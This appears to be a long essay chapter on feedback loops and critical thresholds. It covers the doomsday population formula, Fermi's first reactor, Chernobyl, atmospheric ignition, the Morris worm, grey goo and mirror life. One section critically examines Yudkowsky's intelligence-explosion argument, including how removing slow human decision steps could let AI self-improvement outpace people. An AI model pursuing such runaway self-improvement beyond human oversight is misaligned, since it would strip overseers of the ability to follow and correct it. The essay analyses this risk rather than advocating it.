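Each doubling of the population halves the land per person and takes half of the time remaining. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives the formula's doubling times as about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* offers as reassurance that it extrapolates only 4 per cent beyond its two thousand years of data. That is a short period in years, but under the formula the population doubles infinitely many times within it.

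### How the population left the curve

The next table compares the formula's mid-year values with United Nations mid-year estimates. The 1971 figure comes from the 2018 paper on population and energy use.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1971 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

The real population was ahead of the formula for about three decades. The equation did better than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). In *Papers on World Population*, Umpleby lists his 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter only around 1993.

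But the feedback had weakened much earlier. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* reports that annual population growth peaked at about 2.3 per cent in 1963, three years after the paper appeared. Under the formula, the rate should have kept climbing, from 1.5 per cent in 1960 to about 3 per cent in 1993. The predictions of total population stayed good for thirty years, so anyone who watched only the total would have missed the fall in the growth rate.

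Critics had objected from the start. Robertson, Bond and colleagues (1961), in *Doomsday*, were among those who argued about the paper in Science the following spring. One letter was a joke, but von Foerster's papers show that he took it for an attack, wrote a withering reply, and had to revise it at the last minute when the journal explained the joke (MacEachern, *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*).

A more serious objection concerned how fast people can multiply. From the spring of 2025, the formula doubles the population in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes. It becomes implausible well before then. In the early 1960s there were roughly 35 births a year for every thousand people, so even if nobody had died, the population would have grown by only 3.5 per cent a year. The formula gives faster growth than that from about 1998. Cooperation can speed up growth by keeping more people alive,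 but growth can exceed the birth rate only if people have more children.

Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that medicine, hygiene and better food had driven the population boom by keeping more children alive, without families having more babies. As fewer children died, parents chose to have fewer, and contraception and the move to cities also made families smaller. IBTimes UK lists women's education and employment as further causes. So the advances that von Foerster and his colleagues expected to speed up growth also helped to slow it.

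Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. That criticism is fair to the formula but a little unfair to the paper, which described only what would happen *if* growth continued as before. The paper proposed a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population, that would cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, and it mentioned legislation and heavy taxes on families with more than two children. MacEachern points out in Tribune Online's *Scientist reacts to 1960 article predicting world will end on November 13* (2026) that the global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Some governments, above all China's, used coercion, but in much of the world the rate fell because families chose to have fewer children.

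This brake took three decades to bring the population below the curve, and the United Nations expects the total to keep rising until it peaks at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. People could wait because a human generation takes decades. Friday, 13 November 2026 passed without any global upheaval, as Mosregtoday's *Ошибка формулы* (2026) reported.

### Rostow's take-off

In von Foerster's equation, growth feeds on itself from the first year to the last, with no threshold to cross, and the infinite date marks the end of the process. Rostow (1960), writing in a book published the same year, was interested in the beginning. In *The Stages of Economic Growth*, he sorted all societies into five stages: traditional society, the preconditions for take-off, take-off, the drive to maturity, and high mass consumption. Take-off was the threshold after which growth would be "self-sustained", and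 he regarded it as something for poor countries to hope for.

Rostow expected a country's productive investment to rise from about 5 per cent of national income to more than 10 per cent within two or three decades, led by one or more fast-growing industries. For Britain he chose the two decades after 1783, when cotton was the leading industry.

A calculation shows why doubling investment could matter so much. Suppose an economy needs £3.50 of new machinery and buildings for every extra £1 of yearly output, and its population grows by 1.4 per cent a year. If people invest 5 per cent of their income, output grows by 5 ÷ 3.5 = 1.4 per cent, which only keeps up with population growth. If they invest 10 per cent, output grows by 2.9 per cent. Income per head then rises, so people can save more of it, and their savings pay for further growth.

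Unlike Adams's phases, Rostow's claim was testable. If he was right, national accounts should show investment roughly doubling as a share of income, and output growing markedly faster, within the dates he gave for take-offs. Simon Kuznets, who had spent years comparing the long-run growth of industrial countries, checked the available figures in *Notes on the Take-Off* (1963) and found neither the doubling nor a sudden acceleration in output. He also complained that Rostow had defined the take-off too loosely to separate it from the stages before and after it. Kuznets himself attributed modern growth to the increasing stock of useful knowledge from science, and to institutions that let people exploit it.

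His evidence had gaps, and he had already warned in *International Differences in Capital Formation and Financing* (1955) that data covering long periods were scanty. But these gaps weaken Rostow's case at least as much, because missing records can create the appearance of a take-off. If a country starts keeping good statistics only once its factories are running, its growth will seem to start at that point.

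Kuznets showed that the sharp threshold Rostow described was not visible where Rostow said it was. This does not rule out growth becoming self-sustaining, because an economy's loop gain could rise from 0.98 to 1.02 over fifty years without producing a jump in the national accounts.

### What a good fit can establish

A close fit can rule out some rival descriptions of the past. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) plotted 1/*N* against time and found a straight line falling from about 1700 to 2000. Exponential growth would have given a curve that flattens out. So population growth did accelerate, as von Foerster and his colleagues claimed. But the paper also found that the line does not extend back before 1700, although they had assumed it did.

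A fit is much weaker evidence of what caused the growth. Either growing cooperation or falling death rates could have produced the same curve up to 1960, but they imply different futures, because death rates can fall only so far.

A very close fit does not make the end date reliable either. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) applied the same method to world economic output between the years 1 and 1973. The curve matched the estimates almost perfectly and put infinite output on Saturday, 23 July 2005. It is also easy to rescue a failing curve by moving the date. *Hominid evolution* (2010) preferred a later doomsday and reported no clear deviation from the hyperbola so far, although the original formula gave 11 billion people for that year and there were about seven billion. The line in the 2025 study of 1/*N* gives an end date of 2030.

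*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives von Foerster's hyperbola as an approximation to a more general growth equation. The approximation is good only while population has a small effect on growth per person, and that effect is no longer small near the date when the hyperbola reaches infinity. A good fit to past data is therefore weak evidence that growth will follow the hyperbola in the years just before that date. The same problem applies to extending such curves to a technological singularity.

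Finding a threshold requires measurements from both sides of it or a direct measurement of the feedback. Demographers had direct measurements for population because they could count births and deaths separately. In 1965, asking parents how many children they wanted would have been more useful than fitting the curve again. Even their answers would not have settled the matter for long, because fertility is difficult to predict more than about ten years ahead, as the demographer Peter McDonald says in IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026).

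## The atomic pile and the idea of a critical size

In the autumn of 1942, physicists at the University of Chicago measured a nuclear chain reaction while it was still too weak to sustain itself, and predicted the point at which it would become self-sustaining. The reaction is a feedback loop because when a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and two or three new neutrons, each of which may split another nucleus.

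The physicists belonged to the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, which needed large reactors to make plutonium. According to OSTI's *CP-1 Goes Critical*, an official history, the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi hoped to settle open questions about the design of these reactors with a small experimental one, Chicago Pile-1. It was a pile of graphite bricks and uranium.

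### Fifty-seven layers

Physicists call the loop gain of neutrons the multiplication factor, or *k*, which is the average number of further fissions that the neutrons from one fission cause. Many neutrons cause no fission, because impurities and the more common kind of uranium absorb them or they escape through the surface of the pile. A bigger pile loses a smaller share through its surface, since volume grows faster than surface area. If the materials are good enough, *k* reaches 1 at a critical size.

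Graphite slows neutrons down, which makes them more likely to split uranium-235, the rare kind that fissions easily. In *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, Fermi (1952) describes how his team built the pile in a squash court under the stands of the university's sports ground. They needed 40,000 graphite bricks and drilled 22,000 holes for lumps of uranium oxide. They had only about six tons of uranium metal, the better fuel, and put it near the centre. Graphite purity mattered a great deal. In earlier test piles, a better brand had raised the value of *k* calculated for a pile so large that no neutrons escape from 1.032 to 1.039.

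A few uranium nuclei split spontaneously, so the unfinished pile always had some neutrons. Feedback multiplied their number tenfold at a *k* of 0.9 and a hundredfold at 0.99, and the multiple grew without limit as *k* approached 1. Every night the physicists left a piece of indium foil near the centre, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it.

The foil's activity would rise toward infinity as the pile neared the threshold, which made it hard to judge how close the pile was. Fermi therefore also tracked the square of the pile's effective radius divided by the foil's activity, a number that would fall to zero at the threshold.

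| Layers built | Foil activity (counts per minute) | Radius squared ÷ activity |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | no limit | – |

Extrapolating the last column gave zero at about the 56th layer. Extrapolating von Foerster's 1/*N* also gave zero, on a date in 2026, but Fermi's team understood why their number was falling and could check it again after every few layers.

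Well before the 56th layer, Fermi's team slid strips of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, into slots in the pile. They removed the strips once a day to check how close the pile was to the threshold, and stopped building at layer 57. Smyth notes in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, that the pile became critical at three quarters of the height required by the most cautious estimates. Fermi concluded that the test piles had understated *k* by about 0.003 or 0.004. A team that trusted the estimates and skipped the daily checks could have built well past the threshold without knowing it.

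On the afternoon of 2 December, Fermi told a colleague to pull the last cadmium rod out another 12 inches. "Now it will become self-sustaining," he said, according to the Nuclear Museum. It did, and with all the cadmium out, *k* was about 1.0006. The power climbed to half a watt before the automatic safety rods stopped the reaction. Magnets held these rods outside the pile and released them if the neutron count passed a set limit, so that weights could pull them in. Inserting any single cadmium strip was also enough to bring *k* below 1.

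### Why people can steer a reactor

When *k* is 1.0006, every 10,000 neutrons lead to 10,006 in the next generation. At that rate, the number of neutrons doubles in about 1,156 generations, so the doubling time depends on how long a generation lasts.

More than 99 per cent of neutrons are "prompt", meaning they come out at the moment of fission. *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons Summary*, part of a training course for nuclear operators, gives about 0.00005 seconds for one generation of prompt neutrons. If all neutrons were prompt, the power would double in 1,156 generations, or about 0.06 seconds. In one second it would grow about 160,000-fold, and nobody could push a rod in fast enough.

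The remaining neutrons arrive late, because some fragments of a split nucleus are unstable and take time to emit one. The US Department of Energy's *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons* puts their share at 0.65 per cent for uranium-235, with half-lives ranging from about a quarter of a second to 56 seconds. The training course gives an average of about 12.5 seconds for a delayed generation. The average over all neutrons is then

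0.9935 × 0.00005 + 0.0065 × 12.5 ≈ 0.081 seconds

and 1,156 of these generations take about 94 seconds. One neutron in 150 therefore makes the doubling time some 1,600 times longer.

The result is close to what Fermi observed. He wrote that the intensity doubled roughly every minute, and also that it took about two minutes to grow by a factor of 2.7, which implies a doubling time of 83 seconds. The calculation without delayed neutrons fits his pile less well, because it uses a figure of 0.00005 seconds, which is typical of reactors that slow their neutrons with water. Neutrons survive longer in graphite, so without delayed neutrons the power of his pile would have doubled in closer to a second, which is still too fast to control comfortably by hand.

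The prompt neutrons in Fermi's pile could not sustain the reaction alone, because their loop gain was only 1.0006 × 0.9935, or about 0.994. The reaction needed the delayed neutrons to grow, so the rate at which they arrived limited its growth. This holds until *k* reaches about 1.0065, when the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction alone and the reactor is "prompt critical". In a water-moderated reactor with a *k* of 1.01, the power would double about every hundredth of a second.

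A reactor's chain reaction sustains itself above one threshold and grows too fast for people to follow above a second, higher one. The gap between the two depends on the share of neutrons released after a delay, so it is narrower for some fuels. In plutonium-239, which builds up in uranium fuel as the reactor runs, that share is only 0.21 per cent.

Fermi's team worked well inside the gap. They pulled the last strip out, waited a few minutes for the power to reach the level they wanted, and pushed the strip back to the point where *k* was 1. They then moved it a centimetre or two occasionally, mainly to correct for changes in air pressure. With the strip one centimetre from that point, the intensity took about four hours to change much.

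### Chernobyl

In Chicago, *k* depended on the bricks and the rods, but in the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986, it also depended on the power. That reactor slowed its neutrons with graphite and carried heat away with water, which also absorbed some of the neutrons. Steam absorbs far fewer, so *k* rose when the water boiled. A rise in power therefore made more steam, which raised the power further. The European Nuclear Society's *Neutron Kinetics of the Chernobyl Accident* calls this a positive void coefficient, the voids being the steam. In most reactors that use water to slow their neutrons, boiling weakens the reaction instead.

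The operators were running a test at low power, about 200 megawatts, with most of the control rods pulled out. At 01:23:40 they pressed the emergency button that sends all the rods in. Three seconds later the power had passed 530 megawatts and was still rising, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events*. If the power was still near 200 megawatts when they pressed the button, it was doubling about every two seconds. Fuel then ruptured and made more steam. The pressure lifted the reactor's 1,000-tonne support plate, which jammed the rods about halfway down. The rods needed about 18 seconds to go all the way in, but the explosions came six or seven seconds after the operators pressed the button.

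The rods were slow, and worse, for the first few seconds of their descent they sped up the reaction in the lower part of the reactor. Each rod had a length of graphite hanging below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a rod was fully out, there was water beneath the graphite, at the bottom of the core. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed this water away, and because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, *k* rose there.

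Specialists disagree about whether the rods started the surge or worsened one already under way. Nuclear Engineering International describes one view in which the surge began when the pumps slowed as part of the test and the water started to boil, and another in which the rods themselves set it off. Landeyro and Buccafurni (1991) modelled the contributions of the steam and the rods, and examined how a second surge might have followed. The question affects how much blame the operators deserve. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) revised a report that the agency's safety group had written within months of the disaster. According to the agency's summary, the group used new Soviet studies and shifted its emphasis from the operators' actions to the faulty design of the rods and safety systems.

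Because *k* rose with the power, the doubling time shrank during the surge, much as it does in von Foerster's equation. The surge ended when the reactor blew apart.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

During the war, physicists had also worried about a chain reaction that nothing would stop. Air is mostly nitrogen, and at extreme temperatures nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If a bomb heated the air enough to start this fusion, the heat released might cause fusion in the air next to it, and so on around the world. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts how Edward Teller raised this worry with other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their colleague Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking that it would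 be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to run such a risk.

Bethe and others persuaded their colleagues that an atomic bomb could not ignite the atmosphere, and the army tested the first one in New Mexico in July 1945. The flash lasted longer than one observer, James Conant, had expected, and for a moment he thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in August 1946, in Los Alamos report LA-602. They compared how fast a patch of hot air would gain energy with how fast it would lose it. The air would gain energy from nitrogen fusion and lose it mainly through radiation, which electrons give off as they swerve past nuclei. Most of this radiation escapes because air is transparent to it. If the losses exceed the gains at every temperature, the fire dies out wherever it starts.

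Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists chose values that exaggerated the danger. They assumed that nuclei that came close enough to touch would always react, and that every reaction would release as much energy as the most energetic of the likely reactions. Even with these assumptions, energy losses always exceeded gains. The ratio of losses to gains, called the safety factor in the report, was large at lower temperatures but fell to about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees. This is equivalent to a loop gain of roughly 0.6, which is below the threshold but not far below it given the stakes.

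No bomb of the time could have heated a large enough region to anywhere near that temperature. The region would need a radius of about 57 metres, or the particles from the fusion would escape before they could heat it. Heating that much air would take the energy from fissioning more than a million kilograms of uranium, whereas the Hiroshima bomb fissioned about one kilogram. In a fireball that large, the electrons would also lose energy by colliding with light, which increases the margin of safety.

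The report still left open a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and it called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. It also warned that a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might still cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination, so a loop gain below 1 did not by itself guarantee safety. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction. Even if the sea held twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, igniting it would take a 20-million-megaton bomb.

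LA-602 appeared a year after the first atomic bomb test. In October 1945 Teller had told Fermi that the risk of igniting the atmosphere had been greater at that test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions had relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. The physicists in Chicago could approach the pile's critical size one layer at a time with the control rods already in place, but nobody could approach ignition of the atmosphere gradually, so the case for going ahead with the test rested entirely on calculation.

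### From neutrons to ideas

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing used the atomic pile as an analogy in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, an essay on thinking machines. To answer the objection that a machine can only do what people tell it to do, he compared an idea put into a machine to a neutron entering a pile. In a pile below the critical size, the neutron causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a pile above that size the disturbance may keep growing until it destroys the pile.

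Turing thought most human minds are subcritical, meaning that an idea given to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. In a few supercritical minds, one idea can lead to a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical, but did not claim to have shown that it could. He described this part of his essay as "recitations tending to produce belief".

His definition is the same as that of *k*, with ideas in place of neutrons, but nobody has a reliable way to count ideas. A mathematician who spends a year on one problem may have had one idea or ten thousand, depending on how they are counted. A mind can also be supercritical without its ideas being any good.

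John von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on the atomic bomb, applied the idea of a critical size to machines that build other machines. In lectures in 1949, which Arthur Burks edited and published in 1966 as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, he noted that a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, which suggests that machines can produce only simpler machines. But living things have descendants as complex as themselves, and sometimes more so. Von Neumann concluded that there must be a level of complexity below which construction is "degenerative" and above which it can become "explosive".

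He explained how a machine could reach this level. One part builds any machine from a written description of it, a second part copies descriptions, and a third directs the other two. If someone gives the whole machine a description of itself, it builds another like itself and gives it a copy of the description. If the description includes an extra device, the offspring has that device and is more complex than the parent.

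Turing's threshold depends on how many new ideas each idea produces, while von Neumann's depends on what kind of machine a machine can build. A machine above von Neumann's critical size might build only one improved successor in a thousand years, or none if nobody gave it a description of a better machine. Von Neumann also admitted that he had no exact measure of complexity, so no one could say how far a given machine was from the threshold.

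### Yudkowsky's use of the pile

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter that forms part of his wider case for an intelligence explosion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, drew two lessons from the history of Fermi's pile. The first lesson is that people should not judge the speed of a finished AI by the speed of AI research. Physicists needed years to build the pile, but once it worked, events happened at the speed of nuclear reactions.

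The second is that a tiny change in loop gain can make a vast difference. He argued that an AI in which each improvement leads to 1.0006 further improvements would be very different from one in which it leads to 0.9994. Steady progress in AI might therefore end in a sudden leap, just as the pile's behaviour changed completely when it crossed the threshold, even though the physicists had added material slowly and steadily.

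The arithmetic is right, but the change was sudden in Chicago because neutron generations are very short. After ten rounds, a loop with a gain of 1.0006 is only about 1 per cent ahead of one with a gain of 0.9994. The pile went through 1,156 rounds in about a minute and a half. If one round of AI improvement took six months, the same number would take 578 years. Yudkowsky could answer that rounds would become shorter, or that the gain would rise as the AI improved, as it rose with the steam at Chernobyl. Either might happen, but the pile is not evidence for either.

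A larger difference is that *k* follows from measured physics. All neutrons are alike, and Fermi's team could find *k* for each combination of uranium and graphite in small test piles, then use equations to predict its value in a large one. AI improvements vary much more. One may make training 2 per cent cheaper, while another may open up a new field of research. Improvements may also become harder to find as the easy ones run out, whereas the pile, at half a watt, used up so little uranium that each fission left the next one just as likely. Even with identical neutrons and tested equations, Fermi's estimate of *k* was off by at least five times the margin by which *k* in the finished pile exceeded 1.

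The idea that AI has a critical *size* is weaker still. Size matters in a pile because neutrons escape through the surface, and a larger pile loses a smaller share of them. Nobody has identified anything that escapes from an AI system in a similar way, or shown that a larger system would lose a smaller share of it. AI might still have a threshold that doesn't depend on size.

Delayed neutrons may be the most useful part of the comparison. AI research also has slow steps, such as training runs that last months and decisions that wait for a person. As long as improvement depends on these steps, they limit its speed, even if the loop gain is above 1. But the share of delayed neutrons is a fixed property of the fuel, while AI companies are trying to remove their slow steps because waiting costs them money. If they succeed, AI research could cross the equivalent of the second threshold without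 any rise in its overall loop gain.

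## Self-copying machines, from the 1988 internet worm to grey goo

Von Neumann's self-copying machine existed only on paper, but a program is far easier to copy than a machine tool. On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, on the internet. The network then linked about 60,000 machines, many at universities and government laboratories. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, Morris wanted to demonstrate how weak the network's security was. He meant the worm to spread widely while using too little computing time for anyone to notice.

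### The one-in-seven rule

Several copies of the worm on one computer would be easier to spot than one, and enough of them would crash the computer. Morris therefore made the worm check whether a computer already had a copy before installing another. But he feared that programmers would protect their machines by making them falsely report a copy, so he made the worm install itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported one.

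Morris expected few extra copies, because shutting down a computer killed the worm on it, and people typically did that every week or two. Seven attempts on an infected computer in a week would add only one copy. But he badly underestimated the number of attempts. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) lists a physics department computer at the University of Chicago that logged more than 225 attempts in seven and a half hours. At one extra copy per seven attempts, a computer that already had the worm would have gained about 32 more copies in that time.

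The exception also meant that the worm could keep multiplying after every vulnerable computer had a copy. Without it, the loop gain would have fallen to zero at that point, because further attempts would have produced nothing. But each attempt on an infected computer produced a seventh of a new copy on average, so any copy that made more than seven such attempts before somebody shut its computer down had a loop gain above 1.

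Spafford, who worked at Purdue University and helped to fight the worm, describes the rule differently. He says one copy in seven became "immortal" and never checked for others. The rest did check, and when two copies found each other, one would quit after running a while longer. On a heavily loaded computer the check could fail, and both copies would keep running, which added to the load. Spafford agrees with the court that the one-in-seven rule probably caused most of the damage.

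### Two days to contain it

The times below are US Eastern time and come mostly from Spafford's chronology, which he warns is approximate.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 Nov, about 18:00 | The worm infects a computer at MIT |
| 21:00 | Stanford discovers it |
| 23:40 | Researchers at Berkeley work out part of how it spreads |
| 3 Nov, 02:38 | A Berkeley researcher posts the message "We are under attack" |
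| 03:34 | A friend of Morris anonymously posts instructions for stopping it |
| 05:54 | Berkeley sends out a first, partial repair |
| 11:30 | A defence agency cuts the mail links between the military and research networks |
| 19:19 | Berkeley sends fuller repairs, which the network corrupts on the way |
| 4 Nov, 17:20 | Berkeley sends the final repairs |
| Evening | Most sites are free of the worm |

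Morris noticed that the worm was spreading much faster than he had intended and phoned his friend Andy Sudduth of Harvard. Sudduth sent out instructions less than ten hours after the first infections, but they took more than a day to get through because the network and its computers were overloaded. Spafford's warning left Purdue at 08:18 and reached the University of Maryland at 21:00. Many sites disconnected themselves, which protected them from reinfection but also cut them off from the repairs and slowed the joint effort to stop the worm.

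The overload also made the worm easier to detect. Two people at Berkeley found it because they noticed an unusual load on one of their machines. At the University of Utah, the load rose to 100 within about an hour, when it was normally below 10. A worm that copied itself less often might have kept spreading for much longer. Computer experts told the US Congress's auditors that a slightly different program could have erased files, or altered them for weeks without anyone noticing.

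Nobody knows how many computers the worm infected. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) traces the usual figure of 6,000 to an estimate that the worm had infected a tenth of the machines at MIT. Somebody then applied that fraction to the whole internet, although the proportion of vulnerable machines varied between sites. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network thought that 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate. He put the cost between $100,000 and $10 million.

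People who found the worm during the attack did not know whom to tell. In mid-November DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, set up the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University. It had five core members and more than a hundred specialists who agreed to be on call. The team could recommend repairs but had no power to order them. The Department of Energy began setting up a similar centre the following February, and GAO asked for a body to coordinate security across the whole internet. A court sentenced Morris to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

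### Drexler's doubling argument

Two years before the worm, the American engineer Eric Drexler described physical machines that could copy themselves. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) proposed "assemblers", machines about the size of large molecules that would build objects atom by atom. Some could build more assemblers.

Drexler imagined one such replicator in a bottle of suitable chemicals, copying itself every thousand seconds, or about 17 minutes. After ten hours and 36 doublings, there would be about 69 billion replicators. If each had a billion atoms as heavy as carbon, together they would weigh little more than a milligram and might not be visible in the bottle. After another 30 doublings, a little over 18 hours from the start, they would weigh about a tonne and a half. After 138 doublings, or 38 hours and 20 minutes, they would outweigh the Earth, though Drexler pointed out that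 the chemicals would run out long before that.

Machines also wear out, but wear alone is a weak limit on replication. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) expect a replicator to break down after a finite number of copies, or its owners to switch it to other work. A replicator that makes only two copies before it breaks has a loop gain of 2, so the population still grows.

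The more alarming possibility was a replicator that could copy itself outside a bottle and feed on living things. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes Drexler's warning that such machines could "replicate swiftly, and reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This became known as the "grey goo" problem.

### Joy's essay and Freitas's limits

In April 2000, Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought grey goo to a much wider public with his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* magazine. He grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics because all three might produce things that copy themselves. He argued that one robot can become many, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once. He called for "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous lines of research, and cited the United States' decision to abandon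 biological weapons as a precedent.

Drexler had argued in 1986 that a ban would leave the technology to whoever ignored it. Joy's essay also left open how fast such a replicator could spread in practice, which matters when deciding whether to abandon a field or prepare defences.

Freitas (2000) tried to answer that in the same month, in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. "Ecophagy" is his word for eating the environment. He listed several limits on replicators, including the supply of energy and the right chemical elements, how fast they could disperse, and the resistance of living ecosystems.

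Heat is an especially important limit on how fast replicators could work. Freitas assumed that they would use about 100 megajoules for every kilogram of matter they converted, and nearly all of that energy ends up as heat. All living things on Earth have a dry weight of very roughly a trillion tonnes. At Drexler's speed, replicators would convert the last half of that in a thousand seconds, using about 5 × 10¹⁹ watts, some 400 times the power the Earth absorbs from sunlight. The heat would presumably destroy them before they finished. Freitas calculated that replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4 °C would need around 20 months to finish. Faster ones would run hotter and be easier to detect.

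Freitas concluded that careful monitoring could catch every case he examined early enough for people to respond. The programmer Hal Finney had several concerns about the paper, but in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (Finney, 2000) he thanked Freitas for putting hard numbers into a debate that had too often been about generalities. The conclusion depends heavily on people, as Freitas acknowledged when he named "our determination and readiness to stop them" as the most important limit. A colony that has reached 1 per cent of its final size has fewer than seven doublings left, so satellites that measure heat are of little use if nobody has already prepared something to send against the replicators.

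The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, preferred to prevent the problem at the design stage. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* traces the institute's 1999–2000 guidelines back to safeguards in Drexler's book, which had been discussed for years. The guidelines held that nobody should build a replicator that could copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment.

### Factories that stay where they are

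By then, engineers had less reason to want such a replicator. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a tabletop factory that Drexler designed in 1992. A solution of small organic molecules goes in at one end, ten stages of progressively larger machines assemble progressively larger parts, and a product weighing about a kilogram comes out after roughly an hour. In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, Phoenix and Treder (2003) argued that a large, self-contained factory under central control would avoid the danger of tiny manufacturing systems running out of control.

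Chris Phoenix and Drexler made the full case in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", a June 2004 paper. A free-living replicator has to find and refine its own raw materials, power itself, carry its own instructions and build copies, all inside something too small to see. In a factory, each machine can do one job, while people deliver the materials and a computer sends the instructions. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, called the factory approach simpler and more efficient. The machines cannot escape and multiply because they cannot move about or use natural materials.

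Phoenix and Drexler thought someone could build grey goo, though with great difficulty and little incentive, and they wanted to prohibit anything resembling it. The press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), made their position sound like a retraction. Their argument applies to people who want useful products. It is less reassuring about people with other motives, such as Morris, who wasn't trying to sell anything when he released his worm.

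Phoenix and Drexler also kept the word "exponential" in their title. If each factory built another of the same weight, and people supplied them all with materials and power, one factory could become almost 17 million in a day. Like Butler's steam engines, the factories would multiply only with people's help, but a government that wanted weapons might be very eager to provide it. Phoenix and Drexler considered such weapons a greater danger than grey goo, since they would be easier to build and would attract more investment. They therefore wanted people to discuss the technology in terms of military competition and arms control. Drexler complained that the fuss over grey goo had distracted people from that discussion.

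### Stopping before the first cell

Bacteria are free-living replicators that already exist. HuffPost Greece's *«Mirror Life»* recounts that on 12 December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, appealed to colleagues not to create a new kind, called mirror bacteria. Many molecules in living things come in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand, and life mostly uses only one. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems and the natural enemies of bacteria depend on the shapes of molecules, so they might fail to recognise it.

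Several members of the group had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. The group published a 299-page technical report with its appeal, and judged that the ability to make such an organism was "at least a decade away" and would take large investments. It asked scientists not to make one unless convincing evidence of safety appeared.

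The scientists could not test their fear directly, because the only complete test would be to make a mirror bacterium. Like the physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere, they had to reason from what they already knew. There is also evidence against their fear. A mirror bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could use, and British scientific advisers have noted that its reversed structure might make it worse at infecting ordinary cells.

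Many biologists nevertheless accepted the warning. In 2025 John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute, told *Nature* that pretty much everyone agreed that creating mirror life was "a very, very bad idea". Ireland (2026) quotes him in *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* but adds that preventing its creation is proving harder than one might think. Cara (2026) reports in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that by June 2026 some scientists were campaigning for a ban or heavy restrictions.

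The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers also issued a warning in 2026. In July the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy to stop anyone in the world from creating mirror life, and on 28 September specialists met at the National University of Singapore to discuss it, according to kz24.news's *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (2026). The Straits Times published a call for global rules, checks on orders of synthetic genetic material, and limits on work aimed at mirror life. Most of these proposals would still let scientists make individual mirror molecules, which could be useful in medicine.

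It helps that no company sells mirror bacteria and no town depends on them for jobs. Hughes would have called this the easiest time to act, before anyone has the plant and skilled staff that kept Leuna going. But the controls available now, such as funding rules and international agreements, act slowly. They work only if they take hold before the first organism exists, and one determined laboratory could undo them.

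### What each replicator lives on

| Replicator | What would limit its growth | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Morris's worm | The number of vulnerable computers, and crashes | Each site, by disconnecting; programmers, with repairs that took two days |
| Grey goo (hypothetical) | Energy, heat, scarce elements and speed of dispersal | People who had prepared detectors and defences beforehand |
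| Tabletop factory (hypothetical) | Materials, power and instructions that people supply | Its owner, at once; in an arms race, only governments acting together |
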